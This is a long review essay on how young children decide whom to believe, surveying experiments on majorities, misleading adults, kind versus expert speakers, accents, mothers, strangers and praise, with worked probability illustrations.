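Several people who agree are usually more convincing than one, but this depends on how they came to agree. If three neighbours say the shop is closed because each of them has tried the door, the claim rests on three observations, but if two of them heard it from the third, it rests on only one.

Kim and Spelke (2020), in *Learning from multiple informants*, tested this on 48 American four-year-olds. Children sometimes go along with a group just to fit in, so Kim and Spelke used cartoon circles with faces, which the children had no reason to join. One circle had two friends, and another had none. Both looked into a box. The first whispered to her friends, and then all three said that the box contained, for example, a key. The lone circle said it contained a brush. Children sided with the group, even though only one circle on each side had looked.

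Repetition alone didn't have this effect. When the circle with friends said "key" three times and her friends said nothing, children showed no preference for her answer. The direct comparison between the two conditions is weak, since each had 16 children and the difference is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts just differences in the predicted direction. Kim and Spelke suggest that children may have taken the friends' agreement as a sign that people who knew the circle considered her a good witness.

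In the next experiment, the circle with friends didn't look in the box. She announced that she would pretend to know what was in it and tell her friends. The friends weren't there to hear this, and all three again gave the same answer. The lone circle did look, and this time children clearly sided with her. So four-year-olds can reject a majority that has no evidence. It is harder to say whether they discount a majority that has less evidence than it seems to have.

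In simple cases, probability theory can be used to calculate how much weight a majority should carry. Imagine two jars, one with three red balls for every yellow ball and the other with the reverse. Someone picks a jar at random and draws balls from it. Each red ball is three times as likely to have come from the mostly red jar as from the other. If three speakers have each seen a different red ball and a fourth has seen a yellow one, the odds in favour of the mostly red jar are 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3, or nine to one. If the three speakers have all seen the same red ball, the odds are 3 ÷ 3, or even, and the majority should carry no extra weight.

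Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, used a task of this kind in three experiments with 492 participants. Four- and five-year-olds heard a majority favour one jar, then either heard from a dissenter or saw for themselves a ball that suggested the other jar. They sided with the majority equally often whether its members had seen separate balls or shared one. They also gave too much weight to the ball they had seen themselves. When the experimenters showed children the evidence directly, without any speakers, their choices fitted the calculation. The children's difficulty was therefore probably in working out what evidence lay behind other people's statements, rather than in reasoning about probability.

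Children seem to do better when they can easily tell who looked. Gelpí and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hu and others in which three- to five-year-olds saw two groups of equal size choose between options. The children preferred the choice of the group whose members had all seen the options over that of the group in which one member had seen them and the rest had copied her. In other tasks, children succeed only when they are older. Aboody, Yousif, Sheskin and Keil asked children which way a hamster had run, and six-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, trusted a group relying on three witnesses more than a group relying on one. Einav found in 2018 that eight- and nine-year-olds preferred a group whose members had answered independently to one whose members had looked at each other's answers. Five-year-olds preferred the group that had copied, perhaps because they took copying as a sign that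 the first person was worth copying. Adults take shared evidence into account when the overlap is obvious, but in some experiments they too were as convinced by several people repeating one source as by several independent sources.

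## When do children reject what they are told?

Children as young as two reject false statements about things they can see. But until about age four, they have great trouble doubting a lone speaker about something hidden, even one who has misled them several times in a row. They may also forgive a person's errors more readily than a machine's.

### False statements about things in view

The earliest signs come from infants. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014), a review of how children become vigilant, cites experiments by Koenig and Echols (2003) and others as evidence that babies, some only nine months old, are sensitive to mismatches between words and reality. This is weak evidence of rejection, because a baby who reacts to a wrong word may simply be surprised.

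Roy Pea reported in *Origins of verbal logic* (1982) that children aged two to three spontaneously corrected false statements and affirmed true ones. He took this to mean that they already understand that a sentence has to match the world to be true. At about this age, children also begin to joke by calling things by the wrong name.

Lyon, Quas and Carrick (2013), in *Right and righteous*, tested 104 children aged two to five, and even the youngest reliably accepted true statements and rejected false ones. Older children could also label the statements "truth" and "lie", an ability that emerged together with a tendency to approve of truth and disapprove of lies. In a second study, of 128 children aged three to five, most understood that "lie" and "mistake" go with false statements, but they showed little awareness that the difference between a lie and a mistake depends on what the speaker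 knew. A child who can't tell a lie from a mistake can still reject a false statement, but will have more trouble deciding whether to believe the speaker next time.

These results count against Reid's view that children believe everything until they encounter deceit. A two-year-old who hears somebody call a spoon a duck can reject the claim without any experience of liars, because the child can see the spoon.

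### What children saw against what they hear

Children find it harder to reject a false claim when they can no longer see the evidence against it. In *Dealing with conflicting information* (2010), an adult hid a toy while children watched, then said it was somewhere else. Four- and five-year-olds went to where they had seen it hidden, but most three-year-olds went where the adult said. The 30-month-olds in *Believing what you're told* (2010) were even more trusting, and repeatedly accepted testimony that conflicted with an event they had just seen.

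Clément, Koenig and Harris (2004), in *The ontogenesis of trust*, found that by age four, most children ignored a previously accurate speaker when she contradicted what they had seen.

Oddly, a two-year-old corrects an adult about a spoon, while a three-year-old lets an adult overrule her about a toy. One difference is that the child can still see the spoon on the table but has to remember where the toy went. This fits Mascaro and Morin's view that three-year-olds reject a claim when it contradicts what they perceive or what they remember with enough confidence. It doesn't fully explain the difference, because the toddlers had only just seen the event.

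Children of the same age also differ a good deal in how readily they reject what they are told. Jaswal, Pérez-Edgar and colleagues (*Can't stop believing*, 2014) asked 58 children aged two and a half to three and a half to describe a simple event that they and an adult had both seen. The adult then contradicted them over several rounds. Some children kept deferring to the adult, while others were more sceptical. The deferential children did worse on a separate test of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response. Jaswal and colleagues suggest that believing people is a normal and useful habit that some young children can't yet hold back.

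### The adult who misleads again and again

When a child hasn't seen the answer, the main reason to doubt a speaker is her record. The best-known case is the sticker experiment in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They're Told*. An adult showed a three-year-old a red and a yellow cup, hid a sticker under the red one, and then claimed it was under the yellow one. The child searched under one cup and kept the sticker if it was there. They played eight rounds, with different cups each time. Of the 16 children who heard these false claims, nine looked where the adult told them to in every round and never found a sticker.

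Other children saw the adult silently put an arrow on the empty cup, and they soon learned to search under the other cup. In a second study, a deceptive speaker misled children more often when they could see and hear her than when they could only hear her.

These children may not have lost much by choosing wrong. According to Live Science's *The Best Way to Lie to a 3-Year-Old*, the experimenters occasionally offered a sticker to children who had failed several times in a row, so that they wouldn't get frustrated. But three-year-olds are just as trusting in a game with a clear opponent. Mascaro and Morin describe a 1999 experiment by Couillard and Woodward in which a woman always pointed to the empty one of two bowls. The experimenters told the child that she was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if the child chose wrong. The youngest children saw the right answer after each round, but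 after ten rounds they still hadn't learned to choose the other bowl.

Three-year-olds also have trouble rejecting advice from an obvious villain. In *Young children's trust in overtly misleading advice*, Heyman, Sritanyaratana and Vanderbilt (2013) ran five studies with 212 three- and four-year-olds. In four of them, a puppet introduced as the Big Bad Wolf advised the child which of two boxes held a sticker. Three-year-olds did not consistently reject his advice, whatever form it took. In the fifth study, children believed they were responding to a mechanical cue instead of the Wolf, and they became better at choosing the opposite box. So they can follow the rule "pick the other one", but they have trouble applying it when another creature is trying to tell them something.

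The children's response to the arrow may have another explanation. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2019) raises the possibility that a child misled by an unfamiliar signal still trusts the person who gave it. An arrow on a cup has no fixed meaning for a three-year-old, so after finding nothing under the marked cup, she may decide that the adult is helpfully marking the empty ones. She can't easily reinterpret "It's under the yellow cup" in this way. If the children who learned not to follow the arrow reasoned like this, they had not become suspicious of the adult, and the experiment gives even less evidence of early distrust than it first seems to.

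### Weak self-control or strong trust?

Mascaro and Morin consider three explanations for why three-year-olds keep believing a misleading speaker. They might suspect her but lack the self-control to act on the suspicion. They might be unable to think of a statement as false. Or they might have both abilities but seldom use them, because they expect people to tell the truth.

The 2014 study by Jaswal and colleagues supports the self-control explanation, but the Wolf experiments complicate it. Heyman and colleagues found that children with better executive function, which includes inhibitory control, were better at rejecting the mechanical cue. Mascaro and Morin found no robust relation between executive function and rejecting the Wolf's advice. A child needs self-control to carry out a decision to go against a signal, so self-control may make little difference to children who never decide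 to go against the Wolf. These positions are compatible, because Jaswal and colleagues describe a failure to restrain a bias to believe, which assumes that children have the bias.

The second explanation looks weak because two-year-olds correct false statements. Mascaro also tested it directly with a hiding game. The experimenter told three-year-olds that what a misleading informant had indicated was "not true", and the children rejected it and worked out where the object was. But when asked afterwards what the informant had told them, many said he had pointed to the right place. They did not make this mistake about which box he had touched. They evidently remembered his actions correctly but assumed that what he communicated must have been accurate.

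In *Epistemology for Beginners* (2015), Mascaro and Morin call this third explanation the Optimist Epistemologist Hypothesis. On this view, young children understand falsity, but their trust in what people assert hides that understanding. In *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties* (2017), Mascaro, Morin and Sperber extend the idea to hiding and lying. It fits well with how three-year-olds play hide-and-seek. They announce where they are going to hide, or hide in full view, and when seeking they may tell the other player where to go. Children this age know how to put an object where another person can't see it, so they seem to struggle because they don't think of misleading anyone.

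Children begin to recognise lies at around four. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already preferred a kind speaker's testimony to a mean one's, but only from age four did children understand that a speaker described as a liar was telling them something false. At about four, they also began to recognise a lie from the speaker's intention to deceive, and they kept getting better at this through their fifth and sixth years. Children start to mistrust people whose interests oppose theirs, such as opponents in a game, later, at around five, according to *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*.

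Mascaro and Morin think four-year-olds become warier because they spend more time with other children. A toddler has little choice but to rely on her parents, who mostly want what is good for her, while a playmate may want the same toy she does. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly that the two changes happen at about the same age, when many other things change too.

### Why two speakers are easier to doubt than one

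The three-year-olds in the one-speaker task followed a misleading adult for eight rounds, yet children of the same age prefer a speaker who has been right in easy versions of the two-informant task. Mascaro and Morin point out that a child who hears two speakers disagree can reject one claim by accepting the other, whereas a child who hears only one speaker has to treat the claim as false and then infer that the sticker is in the place the speaker didn't mention. In a naming task, a child who rejects a lone speaker's word is left without a name for the object.

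Strong initial trust also affects the two tasks differently. Suppose a three-year-old updates her trust as in the formula for Ronfard and Lane's game, but starts out as if she had already heard ten answers from every adult, nine of them right. Her estimate that an adult's next answer will be right is then

(right answers + 9) ÷ (all answers + 10).

After one woman has named four objects correctly and another has named four incorrectly, their estimated chances of being right are 93% and 64%. A child asked to choose between them picks the first woman. But if the child meets the second woman alone, 64% is still better than the 50% chance from guessing between two cups, so the child does what she says. Even after seven wrong answers in a row, the estimate is 53%, so following her still looks slightly better than going against her. The numbers are only illustrative, but with estimates like these,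 a child could notice every error, prefer the better speaker, and still follow the worse one when nobody else is available.

A 2009 experiment by Corriveau, Meints and Harris supports the assumption that children start out with high trust in speakers. Some speakers named familiar objects correctly, some named them incorrectly, and neutral speakers drew attention to them without naming them. Three- and four-year-olds both preferred to learn from a neutral speaker over an inaccurate one. Four-year-olds also preferred an accurate speaker to a neutral one, but three-year-olds didn't, apparently because they assumed the neutral speaker would be accurate too.

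However, a second speaker isn't always enough. In a 2012 study by Palmquist and Jaswal, three-year-olds watched one adult hide a ball in one of four cups while another adult turned away. When each adult then grasped a different cup, the children could tell which adult was better informed. But pointing makes even an ignorant adult look knowledgeable, and when the adults pointed at the cups instead, the children chose at chance, even though they remembered who had hidden the ball.

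### Inaccurate people and inaccurate machines

If children trust people because they expect them to communicate honestly, they might be quicker to stop trusting a machine. *Living in a digital ecology* (Geng, Zeng and Huang, 2025) randomly assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, who were just over four on average, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or human. The children then had the chance to learn new words from their informant.

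The children trusted voice assistants and robots that had been accurate and distrusted those that had been inaccurate, but they generally trusted even a human who had been inaccurate. Their trust in voice assistants and humans also depended partly on their beliefs about agency, which roughly means how far they thought the informant could think and act for itself.

Preschoolers therefore judged speakers more strictly on accuracy when there was less of a social relationship to consider. Children of this age can detect human error, since they turn away from an inaccurate person when an accurate one is available. The children may have gone along with the human partner partly out of politeness, which they wouldn't owe a loudspeaker.

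### Strangers who know the right names

In most of these experiments, a child who trusts the wrong person loses a sticker or learns a useless word. Two sets of field experiments tested a more serious risk by having a stranger try to lure children away from where they were playing. The preregistered *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger* (2020) tested 240 children aged three to six on their own school grounds. An unfamiliar adult first told each child things the child knew to be either true or false, then tried to lure the child elsewhere. Children were less willing to go with a woman who had been wrong, and this effect grew with age. They were reluctant to go with a man whether he had been right or wrong.

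In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with two groups of 60 children in a Chinese kindergarten. An assistant who was playing with the child left to answer her phone. A minute later a stranger came in, joined the game and named the child's mother and father, either correctly or incorrectly. The stranger then said there was a gift in a car outside and invited the child to come and get it. The table shows how many children left the room.

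| Stranger | Ages 3–4, correct names | Ages 3–4, wrong names | Ages 5–6, correct names | Ages 5–6, wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 11 of 16 | 8 of 14 | 7 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Man | 7 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Whether the stranger knew their parents' names made no clear difference to whether the younger children left. Across both strangers, 18 of 31 left when the names were correct and 19 of 29 when they were wrong. Among the older children, 11 of 30 left when the names were correct and 2 of 30 when they were wrong. The older children who left also hesitated longer, but only by a second or two.

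Mou and colleagues conclude that children trust a female stranger more than a male one, but 27 children left with the woman and 23 with the man, a gap that could easily be chance. The 2020 study, with twice as many children, is better evidence that the stranger's sex matters. Mou and colleagues also report that nearly all the children who refused had learned at home and at school not to go with strangers. But they asked the children about this after the invitation, when a child who had just refused might be more likely to remember the rule. The published counts also don't add up to the number of children tested.

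The older children relied on accuracy much as children do in the laboratory, and this protected them only from a stranger who had not learned the right personal details. Someone who knows a mother's name probably has some connection with the family, but that is poor evidence of good intentions. Mou and colleagues note that real abductors often win children over with correct names and other personal details. In Sperber and colleagues' terms, the children had checked the stranger's competence but still needed to check her benevolence.

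### Checking a claim for oneself

A listener who doubts a claim can also check it. In *Young children update their trust in an informant's claim* (Hermansen, Ronfard and colleagues, 2021), an adult told 220 preschoolers, correctly or incorrectly, which of two toy figures would start a music box. The experimenters then prompted the children to try the figures themselves. Those who found that the claim was wrong stopped endorsing it.

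In *The Quest for Truth*, many children who had tested a surprising claim and found it false still agreed with the experimenter afterwards (29% with one kind of experimenter and 43% with another). These children presumably knew the claim was false, so they may have agreed because they wanted to be agreeable. The same could be true in any experiment that treats a child's "yes" to an adult as a measure of belief. It is less of a concern in the sticker games, where children who followed the speaker lost the sticker.

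Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024), in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, measured doubt by how much evidence children wanted. In the first study, 60 children aged four to six judged ten statements about animals in a simulated e-book. For half the children all the statements were true, and for the other half some were false. The children then heard a claim about imaginary aliens: "All zorpies have exactly three eyes under their glasses." They could accept or reject it at once, or first look under the glasses of up to 20 zorpies, one at a time.

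Children who had heard only true statements checked 2.17 zorpies on average, and those who had heard some false ones checked 6.63. Much of this gap comes from a few children who checked all or nearly all of the 20. The typical difference between a child from one group and a child from the other is only about one zorpy. But the effect remained when Orticio and colleagues capped every child's score at eight.

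A second study, with 62 children, varied the share of false statements from none to 80%, and children checked more as that share rose. This time each statement came as a separate search result in a different voice. The children were therefore becoming more careful about the whole source of information, not just one speaker. Older children, especially the seven-year-olds, adjusted their checking more than younger ones.

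Nearly all the children in both studies accepted the claim about the zorpies, which was true. Doubt led them to check more zorpies but not to reject the claim. If the claim had been false, the extra checks would have made them more likely to find an exception. For example, if two of the 20 zorpies lack a third eye, a child who checks two at random has about a 20% chance of finding an exception (1 − 18/20 × 17/19), while a child who checks seven has about a 59% chance. Orticio and colleagues ran simulations based on how many zorpies the children had checked, and conclude that checking more after meeting falsehoods is a sensible strategy. They also warn that adults who remove every falsehood from what children see may make children less inclined to check.

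That advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the children heard the new claim straight after the false ones and nobody tested whether their caution lasted. The false statements were also easy to spot, and the children could find the answer with one tap. Orticio told Jason Pohl of UC Berkeley that "in real life, fact-checking is actually very hard". Children also differ in how well they can design a check. In *When children can explain why they believe a claim* (2024), prompting four- to seven-year-olds to explain their beliefs didn't lead them to suggest better tests of a surprising claim, although those who gave more plausible reasons did suggest better ones. Even a child who finds the errors may not act on them. *Trust issues* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Einav and colleagues with two webpages, one containing factual mistakes. Children who could say which page was inaccurate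 still didn't choose the accurate one more often than chance.

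## Whom do children believe when the accurate speaker is unpleasant and the wrong one is nice?

Three-year-olds show no consistent preference between a knowledgeable speaker who is unpleasant and an ignorant one who is nice. From age four, children usually believe the knowledgeable speaker, but in some experiments that included four- and five-year-olds, children favored the nice one.

Kindness matters to young children when nothing else separates two speakers. In Mascaro and Sperber's 2009 study, three-year-olds preferred a kind speaker's word to a mean one's. According to Fobert's *An Investigation of the Epistemic and Social Credibility Cues* (2024), one character had gently stroked the experimenter and the other had hurt the experimenter, but both had looked into the box they were describing. The children therefore didn't have to pass over a better-informed speaker to believe the kinder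 one.

### A nice non-expert and a mean expert

Landrum, Mills and Johnston (2013), in *When do children trust the expert?*, ran three experiments to test whether kindness could lead children away from the right answer. Jarrett (2013) describes them in *Young children trust kindness over expertise*. In the first, 48 children aged three to five met male twins, one an eagle expert and the other a bicycle expert. The twins gave different names for obscure objects, some of which belonged to one man's field. Even without a difference in niceness, four- and five-year-olds only modestly favoured the man with the relevant expertise, and three-year-olds struggled to do so.

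In the second experiment, one twin acted nice and the other nasty, using body language, facial expression and tone of voice. Children chose the nice twin's names 70% of the time, and favoured the relevant expert only if he was also nice. They may have assumed that a man who knew all about eagles would know other things too, so in the third experiment, the experimenters paired an expert with a man they explicitly said had no relevant expertise. Children still chose the nice man's names 62% of the time, and this rose only to 65% when he was also the expert.

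Landrum and colleagues call the bias "troubling", but the children had not seen anyone make a mistake. They knew the expert only by description, and "expert" is an abstract idea for a three-year-old. In all three experiments, accepting the names the relevant expert gave also seemed harder for children than saying that he knew more. Some of them may have recognised the better source and still accepted the names the nicer one gave.

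A nice manner differs from approval of what the child says. The nice twin looked and sounded friendly, but he didn't praise the child for a right answer or reward one answer over another. *Trait or testimony* makes a similar distinction between how nice a speaker is and how positive the speaker's message is, and notes that names for objects are mostly neutral. Landrum and colleagues tested only whom children believe, not what they would say to please a friendly speaker.

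### Showing competence or naming it

Johnston, Mills and Landrum (2015), in *How do children weigh competence and benevolence when deciding whom to trust?*, came closer to testing accuracy itself against niceness. In three experiments with 187 children aged three to five, a competent but mean speaker and an incompetent but nice one gave conflicting names for new objects.

In the first two experiments, children learned how competent each speaker was from past behaviour, much as in the standard two-informant task. They then accepted object names from the two speakers equally often. Angie Johnston told the Yale Daily News that this was a little surprising, because preschoolers are usually good at rejecting someone who has called a spoon a giraffe.

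In the third experiment, the experimenters said directly that one person was smart, gave right answers and knew what things are called, and that the other wasn't smart and didn't know. This time, children sided with the competent but mean speaker.

Johnston argues that young children find it hard to draw a general conclusion about a person from particular things that person has done, and that niceness distracts them. With the label, they don't have to draw the conclusion themselves, but the label also gives them more information than hearing a few spoons named correctly would. Someone who "knows what things are called" will presumably know what the next thing is called, so the experimenter has nearly answered the test question. The children may just have believed the experimenter, whom they had no reason to doubt. Either way, they could put competence ahead of niceness once they were sure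 who was competent.

Children who were better at judging the speakers' competence were more likely to endorse the competent one, but skill at judging who was nice had no such link to their choices. A group that splits evenly can therefore contain two kinds of children. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% work out who is competent and follow her 80% of the time, while the other 60% are drawn to the nice speaker and follow the competent one only 30% of the time. The group average is then exactly 50% (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30), although hardly any child is indifferent.

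Fobert describes a 2011 study by Vanderbilt and colleagues in which "trickers" cheerfully gave incorrect advice. Five-year-olds systematically preferred advice from people who had given correct advice, but three-year-olds did not.

### Why niceness might pass for knowledge

A child might have a good reason to avoid a mean expert, who could know the right name and give a wrong one out of spite. In Sperber and colleagues' terms, the expert is competent but perhaps not benevolent. The chance that a speaker gives the right name is roughly the chance that he knows it multiplied by the chance that he will tell the truth.

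Suppose the mean expert has a 90% chance of knowing the name, but the child expects him to be honest only half the time. She then has a 45% chance of hearing the right name from him. A nice man with no expertise might have a 30% chance of knowing it and a 95% chance of being honest, which comes to about 29%. The mean expert is therefore the better choice unless she suspects him of lying more than two-thirds of the time. But if she overestimates the nice man's knowledge and puts his chance of knowing at 50%, he becomes the slightly better choice, at about 48%.

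The evidence suggests that children believe the nice person at least partly because they overestimate what that person knows. In the third experiment by Landrum and colleagues, children accepted the nice non-expert's names and also credited him with knowledge. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) cite several studies in which young children expected nice people to be smart, or knowledgeable people to be nice.

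In *Informants' Traits Weigh Heavily in Young Children's Trust in Testimony* (2013), Lane, Wellman and Gelman told 81 children aged three to six and 26 adults about pairs of characters. One pair was honest and dishonest, another nice and mean, and a third smart and not smart. Both children and adults preferred to ask and believe the character with the better trait. Some tasks also required them to consider whether a character had seen the relevant facts, a sign of knowledge that most four-year-olds understand in other kinds of tasks. Three- and four-year-olds still trusted the characters with good traits when those characters lacked the information, although even an honest or smart speaker, whom it is usually sensible to trust, can't know something just by having those traits.

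These experiments compared nice people with mean ones, so they can't show whether niceness attracts children or meanness repels them. Landrum and colleagues mention both possibilities. When the other speaker is a friendly non-expert, children might believe a calm, neutral expert much more often than a scowling one.

Meanness doesn't always reduce children's trust in a speaker, either. In a 2018 study by Bergstra and colleagues, which Fobert also describes, four- to six-year-olds preferred to learn from speakers who sounded certain, even when those speakers were mean. In Fobert's own experiment with 111 children aged five to eight, one speaker openly disagreed with another, either politely or rudely. Children thought the speaker who disagreed was less benevolent, but this didn't affect whom they learned from. They also thought this speaker was more confident, so the two impressions may have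 cancelled out.

### Two reviews that seem to disagree

The best summary of how children resolve such conflicts is *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children’s selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020), a set of meta-analyses pooling results from 51 studies and 88 experiments with children aged three to six. When speakers differed in what they knew, children had a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable one. Another analysis found a preference of similar size for speakers with good social characteristics, a category that includes familiarity as well as kindness.

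The third meta-analysis covered speakers who differed in both knowledge and social characteristics. Four- to six-year-olds consistently endorsed a knowledgeable speaker with negative social characteristics over a less knowledgeable one with positive characteristics, but three-year-olds did not do so reliably.

The earlier review by Tong and colleagues (2019) had found less trust in accurate speakers. Its median d was at least 0.60 when speakers differed only in past accuracy, but −0.03 for asking and −0.17 for endorsing when a social characteristic competed with accuracy. By the conversion used above, children in the competing case asked the accurate speaker about 49% of the time and accepted her answer about 45% of the time. The two publications share their first two authors, so opposing theoretical views are unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

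Age probably explains some of the difference. The 2019 medians describe young children in general, while the 2020 analysis separates three-year-olds from older children. Including three-year-olds would bring the combined result closer to zero than the older children's alone. But if three-year-olds were indifferent, as the 2020 analysis suggests, including them could hardly push the result below zero. A negative result means that some groups of children must have favoured the less accurate speaker.

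The reviews also covered different evidence of competence. The earlier one was about past accuracy, which children have to notice, remember and interpret, while the later one was about knowledge more broadly. This difference could matter, because in Johnston and colleagues' third experiment, children ignored niceness only when the experimenters told them who was smart. Children may also find it easier to judge speakers by who has looked than by who has been right before. In a 2016 experiment by Terrier and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds gave more weight to whether a speaker had looked than to the speaker's gender.

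The choice of studies also matters. The 2019 review doesn't cite the experiments by Landrum and colleagues, in which niceness did so well, so they can't have lowered its medians. It does cite the 2015 study by Johnston and colleagues, whose first two experiments found an even split, the kind of result that would lower them. A median also ignores how many children took part in each experiment, whereas a meta-analysis usually gives larger samples more weight. Because there are only a modest number of conflict experiments, adding or dropping a few could change a median noticeably.

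Finally, "social characteristic" covers very different things. The 2019 review drew on experiments about niceness, accents, attractive faces, group membership and familiar people, and children have different reasons for caring about each. The 2020 analysis is the better guide to how children's priorities change with age, but we can't use its average for four- to six-year-olds to predict how they will weigh accuracy against each characteristic.

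According to the University of Louisville's *A matter of trust*, Allison Williams and Judith Danovitch asked 120 preschoolers to learn about uncommon fruits from either a popular character, such as Mickey Mouse, or a woman identified as a fruit expert. By age four, children could trust the expert over a character they loved.

### A foreign accent

One of the clearest tests used accent. In *Accuracy Trumps Accent in Children's Endorsement of Object Labels* (Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris, 2013), 61 English-speaking children watched films of two women, one with an American accent and one with a Spanish accent. Both women were bilingual and recorded every film in both accents, so neither woman's face nor manner could explain the results. They also kept their expressions neutral. The table shows how often children chose the American-accented woman, with the ask and endorse questions combined.

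| Percentage choosing the native speaker | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either woman named familiar objects | 65 | 70 | 78 |
| After she named four correctly | 73 | 88 | 80 |
| After she named four incorrectly | 49 | 30 | 25 |

Four- and five-year-olds reversed their preference when the native speaker was wrong. Three-year-olds chose at chance, much as the 2020 meta-analysis would predict. They may still have taken her mistakes into account, because those who heard her make errors chose her 24 percentage points less often than those who heard her get everything right. With only ten children in each group, that gap fell just short of statistical significance.

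Another 72 four-year-olds took part in a second experiment, in which some of the errors were less extreme. When the foreign-accented woman named three of four objects correctly and the native speaker only one, children chose the foreign-accented woman 64% of the time. When both women had native accents, children chose the more accurate one 63% of the time. Accent made practically no difference to these children once they had heard how accurate each woman was.

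Accent did affect how children explained mistakes. Most said that a native speaker who called a brush a plate was just pretending, but that a foreign-accented speaker who did so when paired with a native speaker didn't know the word. In the first experiment, seven children each agreed once with the native speaker's wrong name for a familiar object. All seven gave the right name when the experimenter asked, "What is this really?", so they evidently knew it and had gone along with the speaker anyway.

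Accuracy won clearly here but not in the experiments with mean speakers, perhaps because a Spanish accent gives a child no reason to suspect bad intentions, and the women with the accent weren't unpleasant. One might have expected accent to be harder to overcome than niceness, since a native speaker is more likely to know English words.

In *The Quest for Truth*, children heard a surprising claim from a single experimenter with either a local or a foreign accent. Almost all of them accepted it at first, whichever accent they heard. The accent made a difference only afterwards, when the children could test the claim and say again whether they believed it.

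### The child's own mother

A mother differs from other familiar speakers because children vary in how they relate to her. Corriveau, Harris and colleagues followed 147 children in *Young children's trust in their mother's claims*. Other researchers had classified the children's attachment at 15 months from their behavior in a standard procedure, the Strange Situation. Securely attached infants use their mother as a base for exploring. Insecure-avoidant infants tend to keep their distance from her, and insecure-resistant infants stay close and watch her anxiously.

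At just over four, the children heard their mother and a stranger give different names or uses for unfamiliar objects. At five, they saw computer-blended pictures of two animals. Some were even blends, such as half cow and half horse, and the mother named one animal while the stranger named the other. Others were 75% one animal and 25% another, and the mother always gave the less likely name, such as "fish" for a picture that was mostly bird. The children could therefore judge her claim against the picture, without having to remember how accurate she had been before.

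Overall, children favoured their mother when the evidence was neutral and the stranger when the picture supported the stranger's answer. The 96 securely attached children followed this pattern. The 26 avoidant children also favoured the stranger when the picture did not support their mother, but showed no preference for her when the evidence was neutral. The nine resistant children favoured their mother when the evidence was neutral and were split when the picture went against her, though this last result is tentative because the group was so small. The differences between the groups remained after Corriveau and colleagues controlled for vocabulary and social class, but other traits of the child or the mother could still explain them.

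## Do children treat praise as evidence?

By age four or five, children can treat praise as evidence. After watching one teacher praise only good work and another praise everything, most put more weight on the first teacher's praise. But when one speaker praises something and another criticises it, children usually believe the praise, even if the critic knows more about the subject.

Praise is harder to interpret than the name of an object, because an adult who says "That's great!" about a drawing may only want to make the child happy.

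### The teacher who praises everything

Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018), in *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, tested whether children take this into account. Forty children aged four and five each traced two shapes. The experimenter put the tracings into separate envelopes, and the children didn't see them again. The children then watched films of two teachers going through a boy's six tracings, three that followed the lines well and three that plainly didn't. One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about the good ones and "Hm, this one's okay!" about the bad ones, in an equally cheerful tone. The other said "Wow, that's great!" about all six.

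The experimenter took the envelopes out of the room, supposedly to show them to the two teachers, and came back 15 seconds later with a sticker on each. She told the child that each teacher had looked at one of the tracings and said it was great. When she asked which tracing was the child's best, 29 of the 40 children (72.5%) chose the one the selective teacher had praised.

Some arithmetic shows why the selective teacher's praise is worth more. Suppose a child thinks that a hidden tracing is as likely to be good as bad, and uses the films to estimate how often each teacher praises good and bad work. Three tracings of each kind are too few to prove that a teacher always or never does something, so the child adds one imaginary case of praise and one of no praise to each count. The selective teacher praised three good tracings out of three, which becomes four out of five, or 0.8. She praised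 none of the three bad ones, which becomes one out of five, or 0.2. If she praises the hidden tracing, the chance that it is good is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The other teacher praises good and bad tracings at the same rate, 0.8, so after her praise the chance that a tracing is good is still 0.5. The ratio of the two rates, called the likelihood ratio, is four to one for the selective teacher and one to one for the other, whose praise therefore gives no evidence about whether a tracing is good.

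Children could get the same result with a cruder rule, such as distrusting anyone who praises a lot, so Asaba and colleagues ran another experiment in which both teachers gave the same amount of praise. The second teacher now praised the three bad tracings and called the three good ones okay. Of the 23 four-year-olds, 17 (73.9%) still relied on the selective teacher's praise. By the arithmetic above, the second teacher's praise should lower the chance that a tracing is good to 0.2. The gap between the teachers was therefore wider than in the earlier experiment, but children chose the better judge about as often. They may have noticed which teacher was better without estimating by how much, although a modest improvement could easily go undetected in groups this small.

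Adults did the task more reliably. Of 86 who judged a child's tracings, 87% relied on the selective teacher, and 93% said that the teacher who praised everything was the one trying to be nice. Of the forty children, 55% said the same about the teacher who praised everything. The children discounted her praise but didn't show that they understood why she gave it, though they may have confused trying to be nice with being nice.

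This is the best evidence that young children don't take approval at face value. Both teachers praised the child's own work, as a parent might, and used the same words, so a child who just enjoyed praise had no reason to prefer either envelope. The conditions were favourable, however. The children came from university preschools, the teachers' habits were unusually clear-cut, and Asaba and colleagues excluded children who couldn't tell good tracings from bad or remember which ones each teacher had praised. The children also only had to judge the praise, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have worked harder to earn it from the selective teacher.

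### The teacher who gives prizes

Approval can also make a speaker more believable about something unrelated. In Tang, Du and colleagues' *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types* (2025), 169 children aged three to six watched a cartoon boy called Lele finish four activities, such as building with blocks. One teacher praised him and gave him a prize each time. The other only said that he had finished, as in "Lele, you have finished building." The two teachers then gave different names for four unfamiliar objects, and the children answered the usual ask and endorse questions.

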